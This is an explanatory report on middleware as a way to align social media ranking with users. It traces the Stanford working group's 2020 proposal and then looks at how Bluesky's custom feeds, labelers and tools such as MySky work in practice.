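# Middleware and user-controlled feeds as a way to align recommender systems with their users

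## What is middleware, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In debates about social media, middleware means third-party software that sits between a platform and its users and decides, on the users' behalf, what they see and in what order. Today, Facebook and YouTube do this ranking themselves. With middleware, users could hand that job to an outside provider, such as a newspaper, a university or a small software firm, and could switch providers without leaving the platform. *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) describes this as replacing a platform's one proprietary algorithm with "a marketplace of algorithms".

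A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the idea of middleware widely known in 2020, and since 2023 the social network Bluesky has run the largest working version. Many supporters now see middleware as a cure for misaligned feeds, meaning feeds whose ranking optimises for something other than what users want on reflection or benefit from. The Stanford group was mainly trying to solve a different problem, which affects how one should judge the results.

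### How a feed is made

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the items a user sees. On a large platform it works in roughly four steps. It gathers candidates, perhaps a thousand or two out of many millions of recent posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from elsewhere. A statistical model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or keep watching. The model has learned to do this from interaction data, the records of what users viewed, clicked, liked or skipped. Next the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

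score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Finally it sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments so that, for instance, one author does not fill the screen.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. When Twitter published part of its ranking code in spring 2023, a like carried a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Counting only likes and replies, a post that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of answering scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. If the user is less likely to like a second post (4%) but more likely to reply to argue with it (3%), that post scores 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.425 and ranks higher.

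Engagement ranking orders posts by how likely the user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Companies use it because reactions are plentiful, easy to record and track interest to some degree, and because time spent on the platform brings in advertising money. But people also answer posts that make them angry and watch videos they later wish they had skipped, while a post that tells someone what they needed to know may leave hardly any trace in the data. At an October 2021 event transcribed in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021), Fukuyama complained that platforms use people's browsing to guess what they want and that users cannot tell them what they don't want to see. That was a little overstated, since Twitter's formula, for example, heavily lowered a post's score when its model predicted that the user would report it or ask for fewer like it. But the company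 chose the size of that penalty, along with every other weight, and applied the same weights to all users.

### The Stanford working group and the loaded weapon

Stanford's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened the Working Group on Platform Scale in January 2020. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's page for the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, the group was to study the power of digital platforms and the harm they might do, and to recommend remedies if appropriate. Its members, according to CIPE's *Francis Fukuyama on the Future of Technology and Democracy*, were Fukuyama, Barak Richman, Ashish Goel, Roberta Katz, Douglas Melamed and Marietje Schaake. Fukuyama said at the 2021 event that the group initially focused on antitrust but shifted its focus after deciding that the biggest problem was political.

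Their report, published on 17 November 2020, defined middleware as any program or service that inserts "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) later took this definition as its starting point.

The group's best-known line compares the platforms' growing political power to "a loaded weapon sitting on the table in front of us", which ProMarket quoted when it interviewed Fukuyama that December. The group argued that Google, Facebook and Twitter can amplify or bury a political message before an audience at least comparable to that of the three American television networks in the 1950s. No one elects the people who run these companies, and users can't easily tell when someone has manipulated what they see. In *How to Save Democracy From Technology* (2021), an essay in Foreign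 Affairs, Fukuyama and his co-authors pointed out that viewers of Fox News know whose channel they are watching, whereas a Rupert Murdoch in charge of Facebook could alter the ranking without anyone noticing. Fukuyama argued that a democracy should not have to rely on the owners' good intentions, even if the current ones mean well. He told ProMarket that a conservative media empire might buy Twitter tomorrow, and the company did change hands in October 2022, when Elon Musk bought it.

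Middleware was meant to address concentrated power over political speech, with user control as a further benefit. Fukuyama told ProMarket that it was meant to increase diversity and choice and to give individuals much more say over what they see and hear. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), he contrasted such control with leaving the decision to a "nontransparent algorithm".

Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the other. If a thousand middleware providers flourished but nearly all users chose ones that rank by engagement, editorial power would be dispersed, as the group wanted, but the feeds would be as misaligned as before. A single platform could also rank posts much as its users would want on reflection and still hold the concentrated power that worried the group. Fukuyama's answer to the charge that middleware would spread toxic content also makes most sense if the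 aim was to disperse power. He expected a QAnon filter to appear, and he did not think public policy should try to prevent it.

### The remedies the group rejected

The group arrived at middleware largely by elimination. Fukuyama summarised its reasoning in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (April 2021), also published in Portuguese as *Tornando a internet segura para a democracia* (2021). He wrote there that he backed middleware because the alternatives looked less likely to work, not because he was sure of it. He gave a later essay a firmer title, *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power* (2023).

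The obvious alternative was to break up the companies. Fukuyama agreed that twelve small Facebooks would solve the problem, but he did not believe this could be achieved. American antitrust law had come to focus on harm to consumers, and a case could take a decade or longer. Even if a breakup succeeded, one "baby Facebook" would probably grow to the size of its parent, because people join the network their friends are on. He also thought it was dangerous to rewrite antitrust law to serve political goals. He cited the Trump administration's attempt to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which he attributed to the administration's anger at CNN's coverage.

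Data portability would let users take their data to a rival service, much as they keep a phone number when they change carrier. Fukuyama argued that a name and an email address are easy to move, but the valuable part is the record of likes, clicks and searches. It is unclear who owns that record, and it takes a different form on each platform, so a like on Twitter has no exact counterpart on Facebook. He compared the task to making medical records portable, which twenty years of investment had failed to achieve. Middleware does not remove this difficulty, since an outside provider needs much the same records to personalise a feed.

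European-style privacy law restricts companies from collecting data for one purpose and using it for another. The group favoured privacy protection in itself, but Google and Facebook already held enormous stores of data, so limits on new collection might hurt their challengers more than them. Such limits also would not reduce the platforms' power to amplify or suppress political messages.

The remaining option was to regulate content or balance directly. Germany fines platforms that fail to remove illegal posts within a day of a complaint, and until 1987 the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to air opposing views under its Fairness Doctrine. Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, thought such rules could work in countries like Germany and Denmark, where people broadly agree with one another and trust the state. For the United States, he asked whether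 a new Fairness Doctrine would oblige media to give balanced coverage to the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. The First Amendment also rules out much of what the left and the right would each like to impose, which is why his Stanford colleague Daphne Keller, in *The Future of Platform Power: Making Middleware Work* (2021), called middleware "a path forward in a neighborhood full of dead ends", though she also listed four practical problems it faced.

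This argument by elimination depends on each elimination being sound, and several rest on American politics around 2020, so they carry less weight in Europe, as Fukuyama more or less said. The objection about time also applies to middleware. When ProMarket's interviewer put this to him, he agreed that the group had "only scratched the surface" and hoped that something might begin to fall into place in four years. At the 2021 event, Nathalie Maréchal, then at the research group Ranking Digital Rights, questioned the need to pick a single remedy. She said she expected progress to take at least a couple of these tools together, and possibly all of them.

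Middleware would still need government action. Congress would have to make the platforms open their APIs, the interfaces through which outside software reads from a platform or acts on it. It would probably also have to make them share advertising revenue with middleware firms, since Fukuyama doubted that users would pay enough to sustain them. A new specialised agency would oversee all this. Fukuyama told ProMarket that if Donald Trump had won in 2020, the group would have abandoned the plan, because a politicised agency could do the president's bidding. Congress had not created such an agency by the time Trump returned to office in January 2025.

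### Heavy and light versions

The 2020 report left open how much of the feed middleware would take over. Fukuyama described the two ends of the range on the podcast Capitalisn't, in the episode *Francis Fukuyama's Proposal to Rein In Big Tech*.

In the heavy version, users reach the platform through middleware. The platform is a "dumb pipe" that supplies posts, and the outside provider chooses, ranks and presents them. In the late 2000s, a start-up called Power Ventures tried something close to this with Power.com, a website that combined a person's accounts on several social networks on one page. Facebook sued, and the service shut down. Fukuyama expected the platforms to fight any heavy version just as hard, because it would undermine their whole business.

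In the light version, the platform still selects and orders posts, and middleware only adds labels. Fukuyama's usual example was NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that by 2021 rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources. He also imagined an intermediate version, a set of "knobs and dials". A shopper on Amazon might turn one to see only American-made goods, and a reader might do something similar with political news.

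By July 2021 the group had concluded, he wrote in *The Future of Platform Power*, that "only the lighter version of middleware will be politically feasible". He reasoned partly that the platforms already filter out pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement, which is slow and expensive work that small firms could not take on, so middleware would have to work on top of their filtering. By that October the group had a prototype, an extension for the Chrome browser.

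This was a large concession, and Fukuyama had already given some reasons to think so. On Capitalisn't, the economist Luigi Zingales had objected that most people keep the default, so optional labels would change very little. Fukuyama answered that the law would have to force the platforms open, but he admitted that the light version "probably doesn't add that much value", since conservatives already disregarded Twitter's warning labels as biased. The concession is even larger for misalignment, because labeling a source as unreliable leaves its posts where the engagement score put them. Labels also cannot restore posts that the platform has taken down, a problem that Fukuyama raised in the same July essay but did not solve.

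### Forerunners, and a wider aim

Others had worked on parts of the idea before the Stanford group named it. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure (2025) traces middleware back to Pretty Good Privacy, a 1991 program that added encryption to email. In 2017, Ethan Zuckerman and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released Gobo, an early working example for social media. It collected posts from a user's Twitter and Facebook feeds and let the user filter them with sliders for qualities such as seriousness and rudeness. Users could also see why a post had been hidden.

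The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram put a more technical proposal to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2019. He suggested splitting the ranking process so that the platform would still gather posts and compute their features, but a "final ranking provider" chosen by the user would decide the order. This leaves the heavy computing with the platform, which can afford it, and gives the provider only the step that applies the weights.

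Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, wanted to do away with the central platform. His 2019 essay "Protocols, Not Platforms" argued that social media should work like email, on a shared technical standard for which anyone can build an app or a filter. He still holds that view, writing in *Enshittification, Despotification, and the Open Internet* (Masnick, 2026) that "Architecture shapes incentives; incentives shape outcomes." Keller's version, which she called "Magic APIs" in 2020, would keep the existing platforms but have them let competitors apply their own content rules to the same posts.

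Several of these lines of work came together in April 2024, when the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held a symposium on questions the 2020 report had left unanswered, including who would pay for middleware and what policy it needed. Luke Hogg and Renée DiResta edited the resulting report, published that December, with contributors including Fukuyama and Keller. It kept the concern about concentrated power but gave much more space to user agency. The report describes middleware as a "delegated user agent" that a person picks and can combine with others. Middleware in this sense covers both curation (what a feed emphasises) and moderation (how harmful content is handled). Fukuyama's plan had centred on political speech, whereas Hogg and colleagues address the whole experience of using a feed. They hope that middleware firms can avoid repeating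 the platforms' misaligned incentives.

They also saw a way around the obstacle that had pushed Fukuyama towards labels. Most large platforms had not embraced middleware, and X, formerly Twitter, had become less open to it, but networks built on open standards, such as Bluesky and Mastodon, were gaining users. Just Security distinguishes the same two paths to adoption, through the dominant platforms or through open networks. On an open network, a developer can take over the whole feed without Facebook's consent or an act of Congress, so people could build the heavy version that Fukuyama had given up on as politically unachievable.

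## How do Bluesky's custom feeds and composable moderation work?

A month after Bluesky opened an invitation-only test version in February 2023, its chief executive, Jay Graber, explained in *Algorithmic choice* (Graber, 2023) how the company planned to handle ranking. She argued that the algorithm is the core of a social platform because it directs users' attention. In her view, the problem was that users could neither see how their feeds worked nor control them. She did not want to get rid of algorithms, and pointed out that even a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts is a simple one. Bluesky would replace the "master algorithm" controlled by a single company with an open "marketplace of algorithms", where developers would offer feeds and users would add the ones they liked. Graber expected this open system to improve faster than anything one company could build alone.

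Bluesky launched custom feeds that May. According to its post *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023), the company supplied the first six, but independent developers had built the vast majority by the summer. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), Zhou, Wang and Zhang analysed 88,302 custom feeds, using data they collected from January 2026.

### The parts of the network behind a feed

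Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that splits the work of a social network among separate services. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee et al., 2024) describes the full design, but a custom feed needs only a few parts of it.

Each account has a repository, a public record of everything its owner has posted, liked or followed. A live stream called the firehose carries every change to every known repository, and anyone can read it. The App View, a server run by Bluesky, turns these records into a usable network by counting likes, assembling replies into threads and building timelines. Feed generators, the middleware in this system, are services that select and order posts, and outsiders usually run them.

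The firehose gives outside developers much more to work with than they have on older platforms. A browser extension that re-ranks someone's feed on X can only rearrange posts that X has already picked, whereas a feed generator can choose from every public post on Bluesky. The feed generator therefore also has a bigger role than the "final ranking provider" in Stephen Wolfram's proposal. Keeping a copy of the data is fairly cheap, too. Kleppmann and colleagues report that in July 2024, when Bluesky had 6 million users, a live copy of all repositories on one server cost $153 a month, not counting the computing needed to use it.

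### One request, step by step

Suppose that a user, Maya, opens a custom feed about gardening. The official guide for developers, AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, describes roughly this sequence:

1. Maya taps the feed's name, and her app sends Bluesky's App View the address of the feed's declaration record. This is a short public entry in the repository of whoever created the feed. It holds the feed's profile information and a pointer to the service that runs it.
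2. The App View follows the pointer to find the service's web address.
3. The App View sends the service a request for posts, along with a token signed with the key to Maya's account.
4. The service returns an ordered list of post identifiers. Developers call this list a skeleton, because it contains no text or pictures.
5. The App View fills in the skeleton with the posts themselves, their authors' names and the number of likes.
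6. Bluesky's software applies blocks, moderation rules and Maya's own filter settings, and her app displays what remains.

To Maya, this looks like opening any other page in the app. If she dislikes the feed, she can remove it and add another without losing her account or followers.

The outside service supplies only identifiers, so it cannot rewrite or invent posts. Moderation comes afterwards and can hide posts the service selected. The operator of For You, a popular independent feed, provides a page where users can look up posts that the feed recommended but their Bluesky app hid.

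The operator of the gardening feed learns something about Maya. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed for academic papers, explains that the token can identify the user. The operator can therefore record which account opened the feed and when, and can look up that account's likes and follows, which are public. Maya's app may also pass on her preferred languages. Operators can set up a feedback channel to receive her likes, reposts and shares. Bluesky also lets readers ask for more or less of the content in a custom feed. In *less is more*, the feed-building company Graze described this to its customers as a powerful new tool. For You's statistics page includes the number of posts a user has viewed there.

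Maya's muted accounts and filter settings stay private, and the operator does not see what she reads in other feeds. Zhou and colleagues found that feed creators lack detailed interaction data and that Bluesky keeps privileged access to it. This affects both privacy and the quality of feeds. If Maya reads a feed about a particular illness, she may be revealing that to a hobbyist she has never heard of, who has much less data than Bluesky for working out what she wants.

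### From keywords to plain-language requests

A feed can be very simple. Bluesky's AT Protocol tutorial, *Write a Custom Feed*, builds one that collects posts mentioning "alf". A popular early feed, What's Science, included any post containing the test tube emoji.

Bluesky's app has no built-in tool for making feeds, so most feed creators use outside tools, chiefly SkyFeed, Graze and Bluesky Feed Creator, rather than write their own software. In SkyFeed and Bluesky Feed Creator, the user writes rules about which words, hashtags or accounts to include. Graze has a visual editor and can also rank posts with machine learning. Flipboard, which makes a news-reading app, bought Graze in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Flipboard acquires Graze, the tool for building your own social algorithm* (2026).

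Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators, and 23 of them relied on matching keywords, sometimes combined with lists of accounts. Even keyword matching can be awkward, because the rules are often written as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Some creators admitted that they did not fully understand the expressions they had written and avoided changing them. Others used simple rules inventively. One art feed favours newcomers by showing only posts from accounts below a certain number of followers. In another, anyone can add a post by replying to it with a particular word.

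Keyword feeds let users choose a topic, so a gardener can read about gardening instead of whatever the platform would rather promote. But every reader of a keyword feed gets the same posts, and the rules do not estimate which posts each reader would find worthwhile. Estimating that requires personalised ranking, which only one of the 24 creators had built.

For You is the best-known independent example. According to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, it finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. Its creator serves it from a gaming PC, so personalisation does not always require a data centre. Users can enter the address of a post and see which of their likes led to it. Still, the feed learns mostly from likes, which engagement ranking also uses, so an independent feed can be open about how it works and still depend on much the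 same data as the platforms.

Bluesky's own experiment, Attie, lets people describe a feed in ordinary language. Graber, Bluesky's former chief executive, presented it in spring 2026. In her words, "the coding agent builds the feed you described" (heise online, *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*). Users sign in with their Bluesky account, which lets Attie draw on what they have posted and liked (Sarah Perez, *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*).

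Attie is a separate, optional app. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues described it as in beta testing and not available from Bluesky's main app. *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company extended it to games, polls, quizzes and small websites in October, though it remained experimental and had no announced price. The reception was mixed. heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) noted that many Bluesky users dislike AI and that the company promoted the October update on X instead. At the end of October, the developer dame.is wrote in *On Attie, atproto, and AI* that neither the worst fears nor the best hopes for Attie had come true.

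### MySky, a feed with adjustable values

MySky, formerly GreenEarth, lets users control the weights, the part of ranking that matters most for misalignment. Jonathan Stray, who works on the project, described its design in *MySky*, an AT Protocol blog post of 24 September 2026. The feed follows the same general steps as a large platform's recommender system, but a settings panel shows each stage and lets the user change it.

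MySky gathers candidate posts from four sources: accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, authors and subjects the user has shown interest in, and popular posts from across the network. It then gives each post two scores. The engagement score estimates how likely this user is to like, share or comment on the post. The constructiveness score rates the post itself for reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect and sincere attempts to communicate across differences. Stray calls this bridging, meaning ranking that favours posts likely to help people understand each other across a divide, and his team has tested its effect on political hostility.

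By default the two scores count equally:

final score = (engagement weight × engagement) + (constructiveness weight × constructiveness)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that post A scores 0.6 on engagement and 0.2 on constructiveness, while post B scores 0.3 and 0.7. With both weights at 0.5, A gets 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and B gets 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50, so B comes first. If a user changes the weights to 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for constructiveness, A gets 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56 and B gets 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, so A comes first. The order flips when the engagement weight passes 0.625, where both posts score 0.45.

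Unlike Twitter users, MySky users can change the weights. They can turn constructiveness down to get something close to an ordinary engagement feed, or turn engagement down to rank posts mainly by their character. They have less say over what counts as constructive, which Stray's team defined. The team also chose the default weights.

After scoring posts, MySky reorders them for variety so that, for instance, an exhausting news story doesn't fill the feed. A panel titled "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how much each score and the variety rules contributed to its position. A user who finds the feed too angry can use the panel to decide whether to change the sources or the weights.

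MySky had more than 60,000 daily active users when Stray (2026) wrote *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*. Bluesky as a whole is much larger, with between five and ten million monthly active users, as Suder (2024) estimated in a 2026 update to *A complete guide to Bluesky*. The MySky team is not trying to win the whole market, and Stray invites other developers to "steal our algorithm". The code is open, but running all of it requires processing every post on the network in real time, which costs thousands of dollars a month. The team therefore also offers an API that does the heavy computing for smaller developers. The team plans to add a language model that scores posts against a description the user has written, which would make MySky more like Attie.

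### One labelled post, two users

Bluesky also has composable moderation, which lets users add outside services called labelers on top of the company's own moderation. A labeler attaches labels such as "spam" to posts or accounts, by hand or automatically. Bluesky's help page gives the example of the American Civil Liberties Union publishing a "hate-speech" label that users could subscribe to.

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a spider on a rose, and Maya's gardening feed selects it. A volunteer labeler for people with phobias has marked the photograph "spider". Maya subscribes to that labeler and has set the label to "hide", so she never sees the post. Her friend Tom uses the same feed and labeler but has chosen "warn", so he sees a notice that he can click through to view the picture. If he switches the label off or unsubscribes from the labeler, the photograph appears as normal. Neither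 the label nor the readers' settings change the post in its author's repository, and each subscriber can choose a different setting for the same label.

Feed creators can use labels too. One gaming feed in the study by Zhou and colleagues uses them to manage AI-generated images. Labels on Bluesky can therefore change what a feed contains, which Fukuyama's light version of middleware could not do.

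The digital-rights group EFF wrote in its guide to Bluesky that there was no easy way to search for labelers, and it called the range of options powerful and overwhelming.

### What the company still decides

The company's own labelers apply to every account by default, while users have to find and subscribe to any others. Bluesky applies some of its labels automatically. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), it uses a service from the firm Hive to score images for several kinds of harmful content, and adds labels when the scores pass set thresholds. Users can set many of these labels to "off", "warn" or "hide", but EFF found no way to opt out of the company's defaults entirely in the official app. Kleppmann and colleagues confirm that some filters apply whatever the user prefers.

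Bluesky can also take down posts and accounts. A custom feed cannot restore a removed post in Bluesky's app, because Bluesky's App View supplies the post content for every feed the app displays.

Users in some countries have even less choice. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists separate company labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, which exist to satisfy national laws or regulators. These labelers apply automatically to people who connect from those countries, and users cannot change the settings. Only the labelers for Germany, Turkey and Brazil had issued any labels.

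Bluesky also sets the default ranking. Users start with a chronological feed of the accounts they follow and a recommended feed, Discover, which Bluesky designs. They can ask Discover for more or less of a kind of post, or remove it, but it stays as Bluesky set it until they do.

If users object to these decisions, another organisation can use the public repositories to run its own App View, showing the same conversations under different rules. Users can also move their accounts to another host without losing their posts or followers. Kleppmann and colleagues call this ability to leave, which Facebook's users lack, "credible exit". When they wrote in 2024, Bluesky still ran most of the network's services itself. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) names two projects, Blacksky and Eurosky, whose developers are working to ensure that the network could carry on without the company.

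## Has the idea worked in practice?

In July 2021 Daphne Keller listed four problems to solve before middleware could work. Outside firms would need to process enormous amounts of platform data, find a way to get paid, cover the cost of judging content, and deal with posts that a user's friends had shared privately. Keller supported the idea, and said the technology and business model were outside her expertise. Bluesky has since provided a fair amount of evidence on every problem except private posts. The large platforms she had in mind have provided much less, because they have mostly stayed closed to outsiders.

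### Running a feed from a living room

Keller asked whether newcomers could handle the data remotely and still offer a service as good as the incumbents'. She called herself a cautious optimist, partly because Stephen Wolfram had told Congress it could be done.

On Bluesky, handling the data has turned out to be cheap. In the April 2026 post *serving the for you feed*, the pseudonymous developer Spacecowboy described running the personalised For You feed on a gaming PC attached to a television. About 72,000 people loaded the feed each day, which used about 37% of the processor at busy times. Electricity, a small rented server and two domain names cost about $30 a month. Spacecowboy calculated that the same PC, on less demanding settings that barely reduce quality, could in theory serve 2.1 million people a day, compared with the roughly one million who like anything on Bluesky on a given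 day.

Graze, a larger operation, reported in January 2026 that it had delivered 24.5 billion posts in a year across thousands of feeds, or about 67 million a day. *Paper Skygest* saves effort by working out each reader's recommendations at regular intervals and storing them until the reader opens the feed.

These results come from a small network that makes its data freely available. For You also uses a simple method, and the full MySky system costs far more to run. Still, the results suggest that limited access to data has held middleware back more than limited computing power has.

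### Competing with the default feed

Matching the incumbents' service is harder, and uptake gives some idea of outsiders' progress. The fullest account comes from the University of Washington study by Zhou and colleagues, who also interviewed two developers of feed-building tools and traced the 88,302 feeds to 41,955 creators. Bluesky's public data do not show who has pinned or opened a feed, so the researchers used likes as a stand-in for subscribers. The median feed had 3 likes, the most-liked had 50,757, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

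Even that median overstates how many likes a typical feed gets. The researchers calculated their mean of 26.9 by dividing the total number of likes by the 49,069 feeds that had at least one, so the median apparently also leaves out the other 39,233. Including them would probably lower it to 1. In 78.8% of all feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its latest posts (the researchers checked up to 500 per feed).

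A feed can succeed with only one satisfied reader, and several creators first made feeds for their own use. Likes are also a rough measure, since people can read a feed for months without liking it, or like it once and never return. Still, only a small number of the marketplace's tens of thousands of feeds are widely used.

The interviews mostly cover successful feeds. Ten of the 24 creators interviewed had feeds with more than 1,000 likes. The researchers classed 20 of the 24 as "community-building" because they welcomed newcomers, settled disputes and posted in their own feeds. The other four were "utility-providing", which meant they set up a feed to deliver a certain kind of post and then largely left it alone. Across the whole dataset, about two thirds of feeds contained no recent post by their creator. Feeds whose creators did post had a median of 11.94 likes, reposts and replies per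 post, compared with 1.56 for the rest, but lively topics may attract both active creators and active readers.

As the researchers were finishing their paper, For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. They took this as a sign that the most popular feeds still reproduce the centralised, personalised algorithms of older platforms. That is only partly fair. For You is personalised and its code is closed, but a hobbyist, Spacecowboy, runs it, and readers can influence it. When a reader presses "show less like this", the feed gives less weight to the people who liked that post. Spacecowboy also tests changes on live users, and one change, tested for more than a month, cut "show less" requests by 5.2%. If anything, the feed's popularity shows that many people who look for an alternative want personalisation, which keyword feeds cannot give them.

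Nobody outside Bluesky can say what share of viewing goes to custom feeds. The For You feed has about 7% as many daily readers as Bluesky has people who like something each day, but this is only a rough guide because some of those readers never like anything. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* advertises 13 million users. This is presumably a running total, since it exceeds estimates of Bluesky's monthly audience.

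Outside feeds are also at a disadvantage because every new account comes with Discover, while custom feeds get little prominence at sign-up. Seven of the creators told Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky should do more to help people find feeds. One complained that the app's Feeds tab showed newcomers the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages explaining feeds to fans of a video game, and admitted that this was "not a sustainable strategy".

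Bluesky also hosts most accounts. Zhou and colleagues write that the company's servers held 98.9% of users' data in 2024, citing *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), but in that paper the figure is the share of account names ending in "bsky.social". Hosting matters less for ranking than it might seem, because users' repositories are public wherever they are hosted, though records of what people view and click are not.

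Two interviewees disagreed about how much of this interaction data outsiders now get. A tool developer said Discover can collect clicks and views that outside developers can't. The creator of a personalised feed said Bluesky had recently begun sending "the same fine-grained data" that it uses for Discover. AT Protocol's guide to the feedback channel mentions "other interactions" besides likes, reposts and shares, but does not list them.

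The code for Tangled's *Bluesky app fork with some witchin' additions*, a modified copy of the app, sends outside feeds likes, replies, reposts, quotes, requests for more or less of something, and a record of which posts appeared on the reader's screen. It sends clicks and shares only to Discover. The official app may differ, but another modified version on Tangled includes an update copied from the official app with the title "Send inferrable interactions to third-party feeds". So the creator seems to be right that outsiders now learn what people have seen, and the developer seems to be right that Bluesky keeps the clicks. If someone opens an article, reads it to the end and moves on without liking the post, only Discover can learn from that.

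The same code counts how many posts people see in each feed that accepts these signals, and sends the totals to the app's analytics. So Bluesky could probably estimate how much viewing many of the custom feeds get.

### Paying for it

Keller warned that middleware would not appear, or not at a large enough scale, without a profit motive. She expected that advertising, or at least who receives the revenue from it, would have to change. Congress never required the revenue sharing that Fukuyama wanted, but hobbyists built thousands of feeds without pay.

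Few creators earn money from their feeds. The clearest exception that Zhou and colleagues found is one of Bluesky's largest news feeds, whose creator estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 from ads over a year. Graze supplies the ads, which make up about 2% of the feed's posts, and the creator approves each one. Readers can avoid the ads by muting a hashtag. The creator gives roughly half the money to projects that develop the AT Protocol.

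Creators disagree about whether to charge. One who runs an art feed thought feed maintainers had a right to "a couple of bucks". Another pointed out that anyone can copy a simple hashtag feed and offer it without ads. That keeps prices close to zero for keyword feeds, which make up most of the market, and the free For You feed makes it harder to charge for more sophisticated ones.

The companies and volunteers behind the tools have larger bills. One developer, whose tool hosts thousands of feeds, had about 150 sponsors and once received $1,000 from Bluesky, but server costs outgrew the donations when Bluesky expanded around the US elections. In March 2026 the developer of SkyFeed, which hosts more Bluesky feeds than any other service, announced that the service was struggling. Graze then joined its direct competitors SkyFeed and Bluesky Feed Creator in an appeal for support. In *Breaking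 news*, an issue of its newsletter, Graze reported that another host, blueskyfeeds.com, was closing and offered to move that host's feeds over automatically.

Keller underestimated people's willingness to build feeds without pay. Her worry about scale looks better founded, since much of the system depends on a few people who may tire of it or run out of money. Spacecowboy is happy to cover $30 a month indefinitely, but a feed that needs staff could not rely on that kind of funding.

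### The cost of judging content

When Keller wrote her essay, Facebook employed tens of thousands of moderators working in dozens of languages. Small providers could never match that, but they would still have to respond quickly to new and unexpected material. Keller suggested that providers share the factual part of the work. If a risqué Brazilian pop song went viral, someone could translate the lyrics once for a shared database, and each provider could then decide how to treat the song. Nobody had built such a database, and she feared that it would also spread the big platforms' judgments along with the facts.

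Keller's cautionary example was the Internet Content Rating Association, which tried something similar for websites in the early 2000s. Users were supposed to filter the web with their browser settings and lists from organisations they trusted. Someone might block the sites on a list from their church, or block most sexual content but use a list from Planned Parenthood to keep access to health information. The outside curators "never showed up", Keller wrote, because the work was hard and thankless and the association offered them no way to make money.

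Outsiders did build labelers on Bluesky after the company opened labeling to them on 15 March 2024. By May, people had announced 62 labelers, of which 46 worked and 36 had issued at least one label, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*. Community labelers produced 88.7% of all labels in April. That share is weak evidence of how much difficult moderation they did, because a program that tags every screenshot can produce far more labels than a team investigating harassment. The fifth most active community labeler catered to Japanese players of Final Fantasy 14.

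The two largest labelers devoted to moderation soon closed, both in June 2024. Aegis, a volunteer service that mainly protected LGBTQ and marginalised users, had been among the first three recipients of a small grant from Bluesky, according to AT Protocol's *Labeling Services Microgrants*. According to *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024), users had accused its moderators of bad behaviour and of labeling people wrongly, and the team decided that it had lost the community's trust. Taurus Shield then expanded to fill the gap and added labels, including one for antisemitism, but it closed after being overwhelmed by the workload and people's expectations.

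*Last Month in Bluesky* predicted that labelers would turn to jokes and narrow specialities for now. Bryan Newbold, a protocol engineer at Bluesky, takes a similar view of the economics. In *AT Moderation Architecture*, he expects moderation services to be the hardest part of the network to sustain independently, "in both human and financial terms", and suggests that commercial apps should support them.

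*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* reports that Bluesky's own moderation service applied 18.3 million labels in 2025, which is about 50,000 a day. Volunteers can add to that work, but nothing in their record so far suggests that they could replace it.

Labels provide a small version of Keller's shared database, because most are public and any feed creator can reuse them. One creator interviewed by Zhou and colleagues built a popular labeler for AI-generated images and tries to judge only the factual question of whether an image is AI-made. Deciding whether a post is harassment takes much more judgment, and Aegis ran into serious trouble over decisions like that.

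### Friends' private posts

A user can let a middleware firm read her own data, but Keller asked what should happen to the data of the user's friends. She imagined a cousin who shares breastfeeding photographs with a limited list of friends, or who claims in a comment on a private post that covid vaccines are a hoax. If the firm can read these, the cousin has lost control of them to a company she never chose. Facebook allowed much the same thing in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when an outside app collected the data of its users' friends.

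Fukuyama answered that providers should not see friends' private posts. Keller thought this protected privacy but severely limited middleware. She estimated that on Facebook a provider might miss content from over 80% of users. She based this on a study in which the average user had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom posted publicly. On Twitter, about 13% of posts were private.

Keller found the usual fixes clumsy. Asking each friend for consent would send people too many requests from companies they had never heard of. Letting friends sue would help only after the data had leaked, and letting Facebook oversee the providers would put it in charge of its own competitors. She had not seen a convincing technical solution either.

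Bluesky has avoided the problem so far because its posts are public. In January 2026 it still lacked private accounts, according to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap*. If it adds them, it will have to decide whether outside feeds can rank their posts.

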